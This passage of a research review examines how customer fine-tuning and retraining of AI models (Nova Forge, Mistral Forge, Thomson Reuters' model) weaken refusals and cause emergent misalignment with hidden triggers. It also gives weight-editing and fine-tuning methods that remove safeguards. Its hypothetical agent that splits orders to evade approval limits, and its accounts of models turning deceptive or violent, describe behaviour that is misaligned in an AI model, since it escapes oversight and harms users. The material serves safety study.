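As one safeguard, Amazon says it trains models to be "resilient to malicious customer fine-tuning efforts" that could undermine its own alignment training. This could protect a finished model, but an intermediate checkpoint has had no alignment training to undermine. Amazon also screens its own training data for unsafe material, which could still help at that stage if the screening happened before Amazon saved the checkpoint. The framework doesn't extend that screening to customers' data.

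The framework's main text applies to "frontier models developed by Amazon". It doesn't specify whether a model that a customer has trained further is covered, or whether the customer's training counts as a major update. It mentions intermediate checkpoints only when it describes how Amazon encrypts its own files. This doesn't show that Amazon has broken a commitment, and it may have tested the checkpoints without publishing the results. Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least once a year, so it has had a chance to clarify how the rules apply to Forge. Its January 2026 evaluation of Nova 2.0 Lite still cites the 2025 version.

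### The evaluation of Nova 2.0 Lite

In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) tested the model in all three of the framework's risk areas and concluded that it stayed below each threshold. Their evaluation is the best public evidence about the dangerous abilities of a model that Forge customers can build on.

The weapons tests began with automated questions. On a hard test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29%, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1%. An outside firm, Nemesys Insights, then studied how much the model helped people plan an attack, using nearly 800 participants. It judged the model below the overall weapons threshold, but found a "meaningful performance uplift" for radiological weapons, where the model improved the scientific and technical parts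 of the plans. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and its monitoring of relevant topics.

The hacking results were weaker. With guidance, the model solved 15% of 40 security challenges, twice the rate of earlier Nova models. Testers also tried it against realistic practice networks and found that it gave a moderately skilled attacker no material help. The evaluation group METR agreed that the model was below the threshold for AI research, based mainly on transcripts and scores from Amazon.

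These results are somewhat reassuring about customised models, since a model that can't do much harm is less dangerous even if it never refuses. But the weapons study seems to have tested the model together with its safeguards. Krishna and colleagues take the chemical, biological and nuclear results as confirming "the effectiveness of our existing safety systems", and the approval for release assumes that refusals, filters and monitoring are in place. An intermediate checkpoint lacks the trained refusals, but it would also be a worse assistant until the customer fine-tuned it, so the study can't show whether the resulting model would be more or less dangerous than the one Amazon tested.

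Customer data could also add abilities that the standard model lacks. Nimbus reports on AWS's product page that its customised Nova 2 Lite beats existing language models by 20–50% at predicting molecular properties. Such predictions are useful for designing medicines, and nothing suggests that Nimbus's model is dangerous. But an evaluation of the original model can't measure the abilities that such specialist training adds.

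Krishna and colleagues extend their findings to one customised model. They call the results "indicative" for Nova Act, Amazon's product for automating tasks in a web browser, which runs on a custom version of Nova 2.0 Lite. The evaluation doesn't mention Forge, intermediate checkpoints or models trained by customers.

The radiological finding shows how much can depend on the filters. The changes Amazon describes are to its filters and monitoring, so they would protect a customised model only if the same filters and monitoring apply to it. Amazon hasn't disclosed whether the new radiological filters are fixed controls or belong to the "safety" category, which approved customers can relax on some models.

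### How far hosting protects

The best argument for Amazon's approach is that Amazon keeps control after the sale. If it learns of a new kind of misuse, it can update its filters for hosted models without retraining each model. It can also suspend a customer. According to Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), its trust and safety teams combine automated monitoring, human monitoring and outside reports to find abuse across AWS and block those responsible. A developer that lets customers take the weights gives up most of this control.

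For Forge models on SageMaker, AWS can keep the classifiers' scores but doesn't store the text that produced them. This limits another supposed benefit of hosting, that the provider has logs to investigate when something goes wrong.

Hosting helps much less when training has changed how a model pursues a goal. Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning to train a model to place orders by itself, and rewards it for finishing quickly. The model might learn to split large orders so that each falls below the amount that needs a manager's approval. Each order would look normal, and nothing in it would trigger a filter for weapons, malware or abuse.

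To catch this behaviour, someone would have to compare the orders over time and know the company's rules. The customer is in the best position to do that, if it keeps its own records. Filters would still help with agents that do something plainly harmful, such as writing malware. No published test appears to measure how often Forge-trained agents develop bad habits or how many of these AWS's systems detect, so this objection is based on how filters work rather than on measured failures.

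The argument from hosting also doesn't apply to Amazon's newest customisable model. Amazon (2026) released Ergo with open weights on 1 December 2026, and customers can run it on their own hardware, where Amazon cannot filter its answers or suspend its use.

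## Mistral Forge and open-weight models: when the customer holds the weights

Mistral launched its own Forge in March 2026 for customers who want their data and the finished model on their own machines. Customers can train on Mistral's computers or in their own data centres. Elisa Salamanca, Mistral's head of product, told VentureBeat that when customers train in their own data centres, "we don't see anything of it". Mistral charges a licence fee for the software, plus optional fees for preparing data and for "forward-deployed scientists", Mistral researchers who work alongside the customer's team. It doesn't charge for computing when customers use their own hardware.

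The first partners included the chip-equipment maker ASML, the telecoms company Ericsson, the European Space Agency, the IT consultancy Reply, Singapore's defence laboratory DSO, and its home-affairs technology agency HTX. Several of these hold material they could not easily upload to another company's cloud. Salamanca also described hedge funds whose private programming languages never leave their premises.

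The software covers pretraining on internal documents, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Salamanca said it packages the recipes Mistral uses for its own flagship models, which, according to VentureBeat, include strategies for mixing data. It is unclear from the interview and Mistral's pages whether customers also receive Mistral's own training data to mix with theirs, as Nova Forge customers receive Amazon's.

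### From scratch or from an existing model

Mistral AI's customers don't have to train a model from scratch. The company advertises customisation "from fine tuning to full pre-training", and its page on custom models describes both extending existing models with private data and training new ones. HTX fine-tunes pretrained models and is also building its own series, Phoenix, pretrained on material about Singapore and on ten languages spoken there. It's unclear whether Phoenix was trained from scratch, because developers also use "pre-trained" for continued pretraining, and Mistral doesn't specify whether it started from random weights.

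Adapting an existing model is better documented. Mistral customised Codestral, its coding model, to help Ericsson translate old code written in an internal language. At launch, Forge worked only with Mistral's own models, though Salamanca said support for other open-weight models would follow.

A model trained from scratch, like an intermediate checkpoint, hasn't learned to refuse requests, so the customer is responsible for its safety training. Amazon publishes a list of its checkpoints, but Mistral doesn't publish one for Forge, so outsiders can't tell which Forge customers start with a model that has already learned to refuse.

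### The safety tools Mistral documents

Mistral AI describes safety tools for most stages of a Forge project. When preparing data, customers can generate "policy-bound" examples meant to reduce unsafe outputs. They can then use human feedback and preference training to teach the model their standards. Regression tests check whether performance has dropped since the last version, and drift detection tracks changes in behaviour over time. When the model is running, Forge can enforce "governance and safety constraints" on its answers.

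However, Mistral doesn't name a safety dataset, a safety benchmark or a filter that is on by default. Most of these tools enforce whatever policy the customer writes. A bank could use them to stop a model from giving unlicensed investment advice and never test whether the model would help someone make a poison. Mistral promotes evaluation against the customer's business goals, "not generic benchmarks", a category that includes the standard tests of how models respond to harmful requests. A regression test detects missing refusals only if it includes harmful requests.

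Forge's record-keeping may be its most useful feature for safety. Forge tracks every version of the model, its data and its settings, and lets the customer return to an earlier version. A company that discovered a malicious document in its archive could identify which models had trained on it and go back to one that hadn't. Mistral couldn't do this for the customer if it never saw the data.

Mistral's embedded researchers might notice problems that the customer misses, but they are optional, and Mistral doesn't list safety testing among their duties. Someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards doesn't need Forge. Mistral releases some models, including Mistral Small 4, under a permissive licence, so anyone can retrain them without paying Mistral. Forge mainly makes it easier to retrain a model well at large scale.

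### Thomson Reuters: a company that did it alone

Thomson Reuters shows how far a customer can go without a hosted service. *Thomson*, its technical report by Chen, Parker and colleagues, is far more informative about safety than anything Amazon or Mistral has published about a customised model.

Thomson Reuters started from Qwen3.5-397B, a finished open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, because it wanted to keep the abilities Qwen had gained in post-training. AWS, by contrast, would direct a Nova Forge customer with 200 billion tokens to a checkpoint from before safety training. Thomson Reuters then changed Qwen's values, added legal and news knowledge, and finally trained it to do research and answer questions.

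The first step was meant to make Qwen more even-handed on politically contested subjects. It produced an intermediate model called Snowdon. Chen and colleagues compared Qwen's internal activations, the numbers passing between its layers, on sensitive prompts and on neutral ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction *v*, scaled to length 1, which represents the unwanted behaviour. The standard way to remove it changes a weight matrix *W* to

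W′ = W − λ v (vᵀW),

where λ sets how much of that direction to remove. At λ = 1, the edited weights can no longer write anything along *v*. The researchers modified this so that the correction fell mostly where it would disturb the model's other predictions least. They followed it with direct preference optimisation, the technique AWS reversed to remove refusals. Here the preferred answers followed the Public AI Constitution, which Imperial College London, in *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach that could broaden access*, describes as an open framework drafted by experts from several countries.

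In the second step, the company continued pretraining on roughly equal parts of its own documents, synthetic rewrites of those documents, and general data to limit forgetting. The general third contained web text, mathematics, code, text in several languages and a few instruction examples. Chen and colleagues don't list any safety data in it.

The third step used two rounds of preference training and two of reinforcement learning. The company introduced safety data in this step, through refusal examples in the preference data and a reward for following the constitution. It skipped a separate stage of supervised fine-tuning because it had found that such a stage caused rapid forgetting, even with varied data.

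### Why gentler training fell short

According to Lorica, the light fine-tuning that had made Thomson Reuters' early models worse at other tasks was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to train an adapter. Chen and colleagues later compared full-strength continued pretraining with three gentler versions, which used LoRA, a lower learning rate, or a shorter run. The gentler versions caused less forgetting, but the models also learned correspondingly less about law. After the same post-training, none of these models beat one that had skipped continued pretraining, on either legal work or general ability.

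The company got better results by training hard and then undoing part of the change. This is called model merging, and in its simplest form it averages two sets of weights:

merged weight = (1 − α) × weight before + α × weight after.

Suppose continued pretraining moves a weight from 2 to 6. With α = 0.25, the merged weight is 3, a quarter of the way to the new value. Chen and colleagues tried four learning rates, runs of 20 to 200 billion tokens, and various values of α. Strong training followed by a small α did best on both legal and general tests. Merging restored most of the general ability the model had lost, and post-training then made use of the new knowledge.

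The result is hard to reconcile with the intuition that the safest way to customise a model is to change it only slightly. But Chen and colleagues chose the merging method for legal and general ability, and they don't report how refusals changed as α varied.

### What happened to the model's safety

Chen and colleagues tested the starting model, Snowdon and the finished Thomson on 11,167 prompts. These covered harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), privacy, made-up facts and other risks. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models passed at these rates:

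| Model | Stage | All prompts | Harmful content | Jailbreaks and related attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Starting model | 93.55% | 90.64% | 94.99% |
| Snowdon-1.0-Large | After changing values | 78.82% | 76.23% | 79.48% |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | After all training | 90.17% | 87.54% | 90.16% |

The finished model regained most of what Snowdon had lost, but it still failed about one and a half times as many prompts as Qwen. With reasoning on, the overall rates were 95.93% for Qwen, 78.83% for Snowdon and 93.35% for the finished model.

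The large fall came before Thomson Reuters added any of its documents. A project to improve the model's values made it less safe by this measure, even though its score for political neutrality rose from 51.5% to 85.3%. The team had been watching for this, but a separate check during development found that refusals of unsafe requests dropped by only 0.8 percentage points. The report doesn't make clear which size of model that figure describes. A company that relied only on such a check could miss a much larger problem.

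The recovery probably came from post-training, the final step. Merging pulls the weights back towards Snowdon, so it couldn't restore safety that Snowdon itself had lost, and the continued-pretraining mix had no listed safety data. But Chen and colleagues give no safety score for the model between continued pretraining and post-training, so it's unclear whether the private data did further damage that post-training then repaired, or did almost none.

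A smaller version fared better. Thomson Reuters' model page, *Thomson-1.0-Small*, reports that the original 35-billion-parameter Qwen passed 89.2% of the adversarial tests, the small Snowdon 87.7%, and the finished model 89.1%. Outside researchers can check this one themselves because its weights are downloadable.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the tests had weaknesses. Another AI model graded the answers, and nobody compared its grades with human judgements. The prompts were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can adjust each attempt after seeing the last answer. Even so, the company tested its model for a broad set of risks before and after training and published the unflattering results, which makes this a useful example for other customers.

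Thomson Reuters also limits its use of the model. According to Lorica, the model handles 5–10% of the AI workload in CoCounsel, the company's assistant for lawyers, mainly reviewing large sets of contracts. The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base* reported that the company has used less than 10% of its own content so far. The company will have to repeat its safety tests as it adds more.

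### Amazon Ergo and the cost of retraining

Organisations can do the same with Amazon's Ergo, a considerably larger model. Gillin (2026) reports in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* that Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion at a time. Its licence lets organisations modify, retrain and redistribute it without charge, subject to an acceptable-use policy.

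Amazon appears to have released only the finished model. Its announcement describes a reasoning model that can already carry out long tasks and doesn't mention a base model or any earlier checkpoint. A customer would therefore start from a post-trained model, as Thomson Reuters did.

The cost of training on a given amount of text depends roughly on how many parameters the model uses at once. Ergo uses 55 billion and the large Qwen 17 billion, so the same programme would need about 3.2 times as much computation. Thomson Reuters' final run cost at most $450,000, which suggests a cost below $1.5 million for Ergo. This estimate is rough because a model with 1.1 trillion parameters also needs much more memory, and most of Thomson Reuters' $40 million went on people, research and infrastructure. But many large companies could afford a project like that of Chen and colleagues, who used no more than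 three dozen technical staff and 368 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and finished three months after their first experiments with Qwen.

### What the provider gives up and the customer gains

Amazon can apply filters, abuse detection and suspensions to hosted models, but not to a copy that a customer holds itself. A licence can still forbid misuse, but the provider has to discover a violation before it can sue, and the model keeps working in the meantime.

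Flaws also become harder to fix. If Alibaba found a serious flaw in Qwen, it could publish corrected weights, but installing them would not be enough for Thomson Reuters, which would have to repeat its training on the new version or find a way to fix its existing model. A customer with fewer staff might keep the flawed model.

How much this matters to the public depends on who else gets the weights. Ericsson, which holds its model's weights, is a known company with a contract and a reputation to protect. Anyone can download open weights, including people no provider would accept as customers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, warns that harmful abilities can spread irreversibly through open-weight models and that people can remove the safeguards quickly and cheaply. A private model can create the same risk if someone steals it, and its weights may also contain traces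 of the confidential documents it was trained on.

In return, the customer gains privacy and independence. Salamanca described companies whose products crashed when the provider of a closed model released a new version that gave longer answers. A company with its own copy of a model decides when to change it, and can keep using it if the provider raises prices, goes out of business or loses permission to operate in the company's country.

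The customer can also inspect the model much more closely. Chen and colleagues left the adversarial-test scores for closed models blank because hidden filters between the user and the model would have made the comparison unfair. A tester who has the weights can run the model without those filters and look at its internal activations. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes properties of backdoored models that could be used to build a practical scanner for open weights. Such a scanner would be especially useful to companies like Thomson Reuters, which had no control over the data Alibaba used to train Qwen.

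Customers can also add their own filters. NVIDIA publishes a "safety recipe" for open models, with protections for each stage from training to use. But the customer has to choose, install and update these protections, and an employee with enough access can turn them off.

### Guidance and a set of tests from NVIDIA and Microsoft

In October 2026, NVIDIA and Microsoft published guidance for businesses that face these choices. According to *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026), the guidance offers a common way to classify the risks of open-weight models, along with evaluations and controls.

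Model Risk Bench turns the guidance into a set of tools. IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a cycle in which a company tests a model, trains it to correct the weaknesses and tests it again. Cisco's contributions include models and tools for code security, personal data and tracing a model's origin. Goodfire, which studies how AI models work internally, is developing monitors with NVIDIA that look for signs of harmful intent in a model's activations. These monitors need access to the model's internals, which a customer with its own copy has, so the customer could run them without the provider's help. IT之家 dates the launch to 1 December, while Scale AI, which sells training data and services to AI developers, places it alongside the October guidance.

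Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) reports some of the first published results from this approach. Scale wrote tests for risks that had no public test yet, then retrained models from NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron family. Most of the tests paired a request the model should refuse with a similar one it should carry out, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing everything.

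| Risk | Model | Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting job candidates by religion, immigration status or age | Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | Requests refused | 8% | 59% |
| Hidden instructions that waste computing | Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | Decoys resisted | 47% | 93% |
| Threats to national security and public safety | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Risk score (lower is better) | 25.8 | 15.3 |

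The retrained Bolt still completed 99.8% of the lawful hiring tasks, and the improvement carried over to areas it wasn't trained on, such as tenant screening. But it still complied with about two-fifths of the discriminatory requests. Resisting the decoys also cut the cost of running the model by more than 70%. In a fourth test, Lightning flagged a missing fact 86% of the time when it reasoned step by step and only 37% when it didn't. Scale doesn't report how Lightning did on that test before the training, so it is unclear how much the training helped.

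Scale sells this retraining as a service and also wrote the tests, including FORTRESS, the source of the national-security score, so it had a strong incentive to choose problems it could fix. The results are still encouraging because each round of training needed little computing power, and Scale says the models kept their general abilities. If tests by other groups confirm the gains, even a company that can't afford a programme like Thomson Reuters' could afford to add refusals to its model.

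Scale says these gains are especially important for intelligence analysts on networks cut off from the internet, where the model has "no external filter to fall back on". An isolated network rules out a filter on the provider's servers, but the network's owner could install one locally. The more serious limitation for customers with private data is that Scale retrained standard Nemotron models but didn't then train them on a company's documents, so its figures don't show whether the new refusals would survive that further training.

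## Fine-tuning experiments: how harmless data weakens safety training

A company that fine-tunes a finished model usually doesn't intend to remove the provider's safety training. But experiments since 2023 have found that fine-tuning even on harmless data, such as customers' questions paired with good answers, can make a model more likely to carry out harmful requests. The size of the effect varies enormously with the model, the data and the training settings.

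Qi, Zeng and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 chat model on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests covering the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that received the worst grade.

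| Model | Ordinary training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about pictures) | 0% | 18.8% |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than other refusals, so a company that tested only for violent content would have underestimated the damage. Both models are long out of date, but later experiments have found the same kind of damage in other models.

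### "Unforgotten Safety"

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treated the loss of refusals as catastrophic forgetting and tested whether methods designed to prevent forgetting would stop it. They first gave safety training to versions of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B that had none. The training set had 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, plus 5,000 harmless requests that sound dangerous, to discourage the models from refusing too much.

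They then fine-tuned the models as a customer might, on one of three ordinary datasets: 5,000 school mathematics problems, 5,000 sentences from film reviews to label as positive or negative, or 10,000 Python programming tasks. In the poisoned variants, 10% of the examples were harmful requests with harmful answers. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model carried out, as judged by a safety classifier, averaged over three public test sets.

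Llama 2 carried out 66.0% of harmful requests after plain fine-tuning on clean mathematics data, 46.4% after training on code, and 6.2% after training on film reviews. All the rates were lower before fine-tuning, but the paper shows those earlier rates only in a chart. The form of the answers may explain the gap between datasets, though this is a guess that the paper doesn't test. Mathematics examples may teach a model to start working through whatever it receives, while film reviews teach it to reply "positive" or "negative", which gives an attacker little help.

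The method that worked best overall was dark experience replay (DER). Before the customer's training begins, the provider runs its safety-trained model on a small set of harmful requests and saves the logits, the raw scores the model gives to each possible next token. Training then minimises

loss = error on the customer's data + λ × (current logits − saved logits)²,

where the second term is an average over the saved requests and λ sets its importance. The model can learn mathematics freely, but any drift in how it reacts to a harmful request raises the loss.

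Two other methods store safety examples for use during fine-tuning. Refresh learning replays them and adds a small unlearning step before each update, so that the model doesn't memorise old material too rigidly. A-GEM checks each update against them and removes any part that would make the model worse at refusing.

The remaining methods don't use stored safety examples during the customer's training. Learning without forgetting (LwF) keeps the model's internal response to the customer's data close to the safety-trained model's. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates how much each weight matters for safety and penalises changes to the important ones. MagMax merges the weights from before and after the customer's training.

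For the poisoned data, Alssum and colleagues also tested three existing defences. SafeInstr mixes refusals into the customer's data, Lisa alternates between safety training and the customer's task, and SafeLoRA corrects the adapter after training. These were the attack success rates for Llama 2:

| Method | Mathematics: clean / poisoned | Film reviews: clean / poisoned | Code: clean / poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
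| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% / 76.7% | 6.2% / 78.3% | 46.4% / 86.9% |
| DER | 0.5% / 2.3% | 0.7% / 5.9% | 0.5% / 1.7% |
| Refresh learning | 0.2% / not tested | 0.2% / not tested | 0.0% / not tested |
| A-GEM | 0.9% / 16.6% | 1.6% / 15.0% | 0.4% / 6.8% |
| LwF | 2.7% / 2.7% | 2.1% / 2.1% | 4.3% / 4.3% |
| EWC | 44.8% / not tested | 1.6% / not tested | 8.7% / not tested |
| MagMax | 16.0% / not tested | 2.2% / not tested | 9.3% / not tested |
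| SafeInstr | not given / 5.8% | not given / 6.4% | not given / 7.2% |
| Lisa | 0% / 1.8% | not given / 6.6% | not given / 1.2% |
| SafeLoRA | not given / 24.4% | not given / 72.4% | not given / 35.5% |

LwF's attack success rates are identical with clean and poisoned data on all three tasks, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, so one set may be a copying error. In any case, LwF failed when harmful examples made up 20% of the mathematics data, as attack success jumped to 55.6%. With DER, it reached only 4.8% when they made up 30%.

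The methods that protected safety training also made the models less useful. On clean data, DER lowered the mathematics score from 24.8 to 22.0, and EWC cut the coding score from 20.7 to 8.5. After training on poisoned data, models protected by DER refused 9–16% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with about 1% for plain fine-tuning. These refusals would matter to a hospital or a security firm, because many of its legitimate questions sound dangerous.

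These models had learned to refuse from only 10,000 examples. Commercial providers do far more safety training, so the 66% figure may overstate the effect on a finished commercial model.

### Why ordinary examples undo refusals

Part of the explanation may be that refusal depends on a small part of what a model does. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) summarises earlier evidence that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. If the answer opens with "I can't help", a refusal follows, and if it opens with "Sure", the model usually complies. Ordinary training examples nearly always begin the task straight away, so they could make the model more likely to do the same for every request. Other work cited in *SafeAnchor* traces refusal to a single direction in the model's activations. Thomson Reuters edited this kind of direction to make Qwen more even-handed.

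*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) cites research in which the weight changes behind safety could not be cleanly separated from those behind general ability. If that is right, a method that protects only a "safety part" of the model will either leave some of the safety training unprotected or interfere with learning.

The arithmetic of training shows how an update can undo refusals by accident. Let g be the slope of the error on the customer's data, s the slope of the error on safety examples, and η the learning rate. One small training step changes the safety error by approximately

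−η × (g · s).

If g · s is negative, the step that helps the customer's task makes the model worse at refusing. Take a model with two weights, where g = (3, −1) and s = (0, 1). Then g · s = −1, and the safety error rises by η. A-GEM replaces g with

g − ((g · s) / (s · s)) × s = (3, 0),

which keeps the useful part of the step and drops the harmful part. A-GEM did nearly as well as DER on clean data, which suggests that accidental conflicts of this kind account for much of the damage. It did worse on poisoned data, where the harmful examples directly oppose the refusals.

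A set of mathematics problems contains no harmful requests, so fine-tuning on it alone does not correct any accidental weakening of the model's refusals. Mixing in earlier training data helps the model retain what it learned from that data, but this protects refusals only if the mix includes examples of them.

### Models trained on medical, legal and financial data

Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals much more than its general knowledge. They fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on medical exam questions, then legal reasoning, then code, with 5,000 examples of each. Its score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test that AWS used to measure forgetting in its review-sorting experiment, fell only from 46.1 to 44.8, while its safety score fell from 91.4 to 43.6. A company that tested only general knowledge would have missed the drop in safety.

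The safety score averages refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias, so it doesn't isolate refusals. The starting value of 91.4 also looks high. Even with perfect scores on the other two parts, the model would have needed at least 74.2 for truthfulness. That is a high score for a small model from 2023, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

Paramkusham found much less damage after fine-tuning three small models (TinyLlama, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, with 1 to 2.6 billion parameters) on health, legal and financial data, repeating each run with three random seeds. Among the models that had safety training, the success rate of 200 harmful requests rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The largest rise was 10.3 points, for Gemma 2 on health data. Gemma's truthfulness fell by 5.6 to 6.9 points on health and finance, while Llama's rose by about 2 points on law and finance.

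A punctuation mismatch made one model's safety appear to collapse in an earlier version of Paramkusham's analysis. The scoring software searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but the model used curly ones, so the software counted its refusals as successful attacks. Correcting the error cut that model's attack rate several-fold. Readers who see a dramatic before-and-after figure should check how the study detected refusals.

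Results for specialist medical models are also mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical fine-tuning made UltraMedical safer but made Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe less safe. The paper suggests that training on clinical questions rewards models for complying with requests, and that preserving safety takes deliberate effort.

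All of this evidence concerns fine-tuning, and there is less evidence on continued pretraining. *SoSBench* (2025), which tested models on hazardous science questions, found that specialist models were no safer than general ones. It suggests that continued training on a field's literature erodes safety in models such as BioMistral, and that specialists built from base models, such as Med-LLaMA, receive too little safety training afterwards. Med-LLaMA's route resembles the one a Nova Forge customer takes when starting from an intermediate checkpoint. But *SoSBench* proposes these explanations for low scores without measuring a model immediately before and after the training.

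No published study appears to have made that measurement for continued pretraining on medical, legal, financial or security text. Thomson Reuters came closest, but it published no safety score for the model after continued pretraining and before post-training.

### What the rehearsal has to contain

The effect of adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data has varied widely. In Alssum and colleagues' SafeInstr runs, adding refusals equal to 5% of the customer's data cut attack success on poisoned data from 77–87% to 6–7%. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the safety score fell from 91.4 to 64.8 with 10% safety data mixed in, and to 43.6 without it. Qi and colleagues found that adding 250 safety examples to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 lowered it only to 22.1%. In Paramkusham's experiment, replaying safety data raised attack success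 by an average of 9.6 points.

The contents of the safety data probably explain much of the difference. Alssum and colleagues replayed examples from the same set that had taught their models to refuse. Qi and colleagues didn't have the reinforcement learning data that had taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse, so they could only approximate it. Paramkusham replayed the preferred answers from a public set of conversations. Someone had only liked these answers better than the alternatives, so many may not have been refusals. In law and finance, the replay run also used more domain data than the run without replay, which makes the two harder to compare.

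This favours providers, who hold the original safety data. It also means that the content of the safety data in a Nova Forge recipe matters as well as its share, which is under 1% in AWS's sample text recipes. Alssum and colleagues found that DER and Lisa held attack success to 3–4% on poisoned mathematics data when safety examples equalled 1% of the customer's data. A small share can therefore be enough, at least with methods more elaborate than simple mixing. But if Amazon's "rai" examples mostly discuss ethical principles and seldom include refusals, they may reinforce the wrong skill.

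DER would suit a hosted service well, because the provider could save the logits and apply the penalty without showing the customer its weights or safety data. AWS hasn't disclosed whether its "robust adaptation method" works this way. An intermediate checkpoint has no refusals to save, though a provider could perhaps use its finished model's refusals instead. Providers could also teach safety earlier. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Mid-Training* that safety learned in mid-training largely survived later fine-tuning on general data.

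Guo and colleagues' method, SafeAnchor, identifies the changes to an adapter that most affect safety, steers the customer's training away from them, and retrains briefly on safety examples if refusals fall by more than 5%. It kept the safety score at 85.2 and scored only 1.3 points below plain fine-tuning on the customer's tasks.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusals in that the model gives harmful answers to people who didn't ask for anything harmful. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model sometimes recommended violence as a way to make money quickly or argued for eradicating humanity.

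*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for their interesting results. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, which is the fairer estimate.

Two controls helped locate the cause. Models trained on secure code didn't become misaligned, so programming data alone wasn't responsible. Models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching didn't become misaligned either, so the apparent intention behind the code seemed to matter more than the code itself.

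*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, also found emergent misalignment after training on incorrect answers in many fields. It traced the effect to the training strengthening internal features that represent badly behaved characters. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that the training wears away the model's earlier alignment. If so, emergent misalignment would be more like the ordinary loss of refusals.

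Later replications found that the effect varies greatly between models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open-weight models on secure and insecure code, twice each. Only the two largest instruction-tuned models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned both times. Three others became misaligned once.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause the problem. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data, and scored each as

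shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

so that 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Mistral's Ministral 3 14B had the largest average shift, 0.565. It also lost 6.7 points of general ability, so some of that may be plain damage. Llama 3.3 70B came next at 0.306. The two newest models shifted least, Gemma 4 31B by 0.079 and Qwen3.8 27B by 0.001. The Qwen result may owe something to its unusual design, because the adapter reached only part of the network. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no shift.

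Refusal rates hardly changed in these experiments. Even Ministral refused only 6.3 percentage points less often, on average. A company that tested only whether its model still refused harmful requests could therefore miss a large rise in deception.

### Repairs that work and repairs that hide the problem

The easiest fix is to stop training early. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints throughout training and found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping in time avoided it and kept at least 90% of the new skill. For GPT-4o, where they couldn't save checkpoints, cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill.

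Schreiber and Goldstein found the safe point to stop training by comparing each model with a twin trained on secure code, but a company has no flawless version of its own archive to train a twin on. Early stopping also failed when the training data resembled the harm. Training on reckless medical advice made all 12 models misaligned, and no stopping point avoided this while keeping 90% of the skill.

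*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reported that a small amount of harmless data could reverse emergent misalignment. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that mixing in harmless data can leave misalignment that ordinary questions rarely reveal. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and helpful, harmless conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, even when 90% of the mix was insecure code. When they asked it to write its answers inside a Python template, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code in the mix and 25.0% with 90%. Even 5% insecure code left some misalignment of this kind.

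Training on harmless conversations afterwards had a similar result. After 10,000 of them, a model could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembled code. GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching-purposes data also became misaligned when prompts mentioned education, so that data was a less reliable control than it had seemed. Unlike a trigger an attacker would choose, these triggers formed unintentionally, because the bad examples shared a recognisable style.

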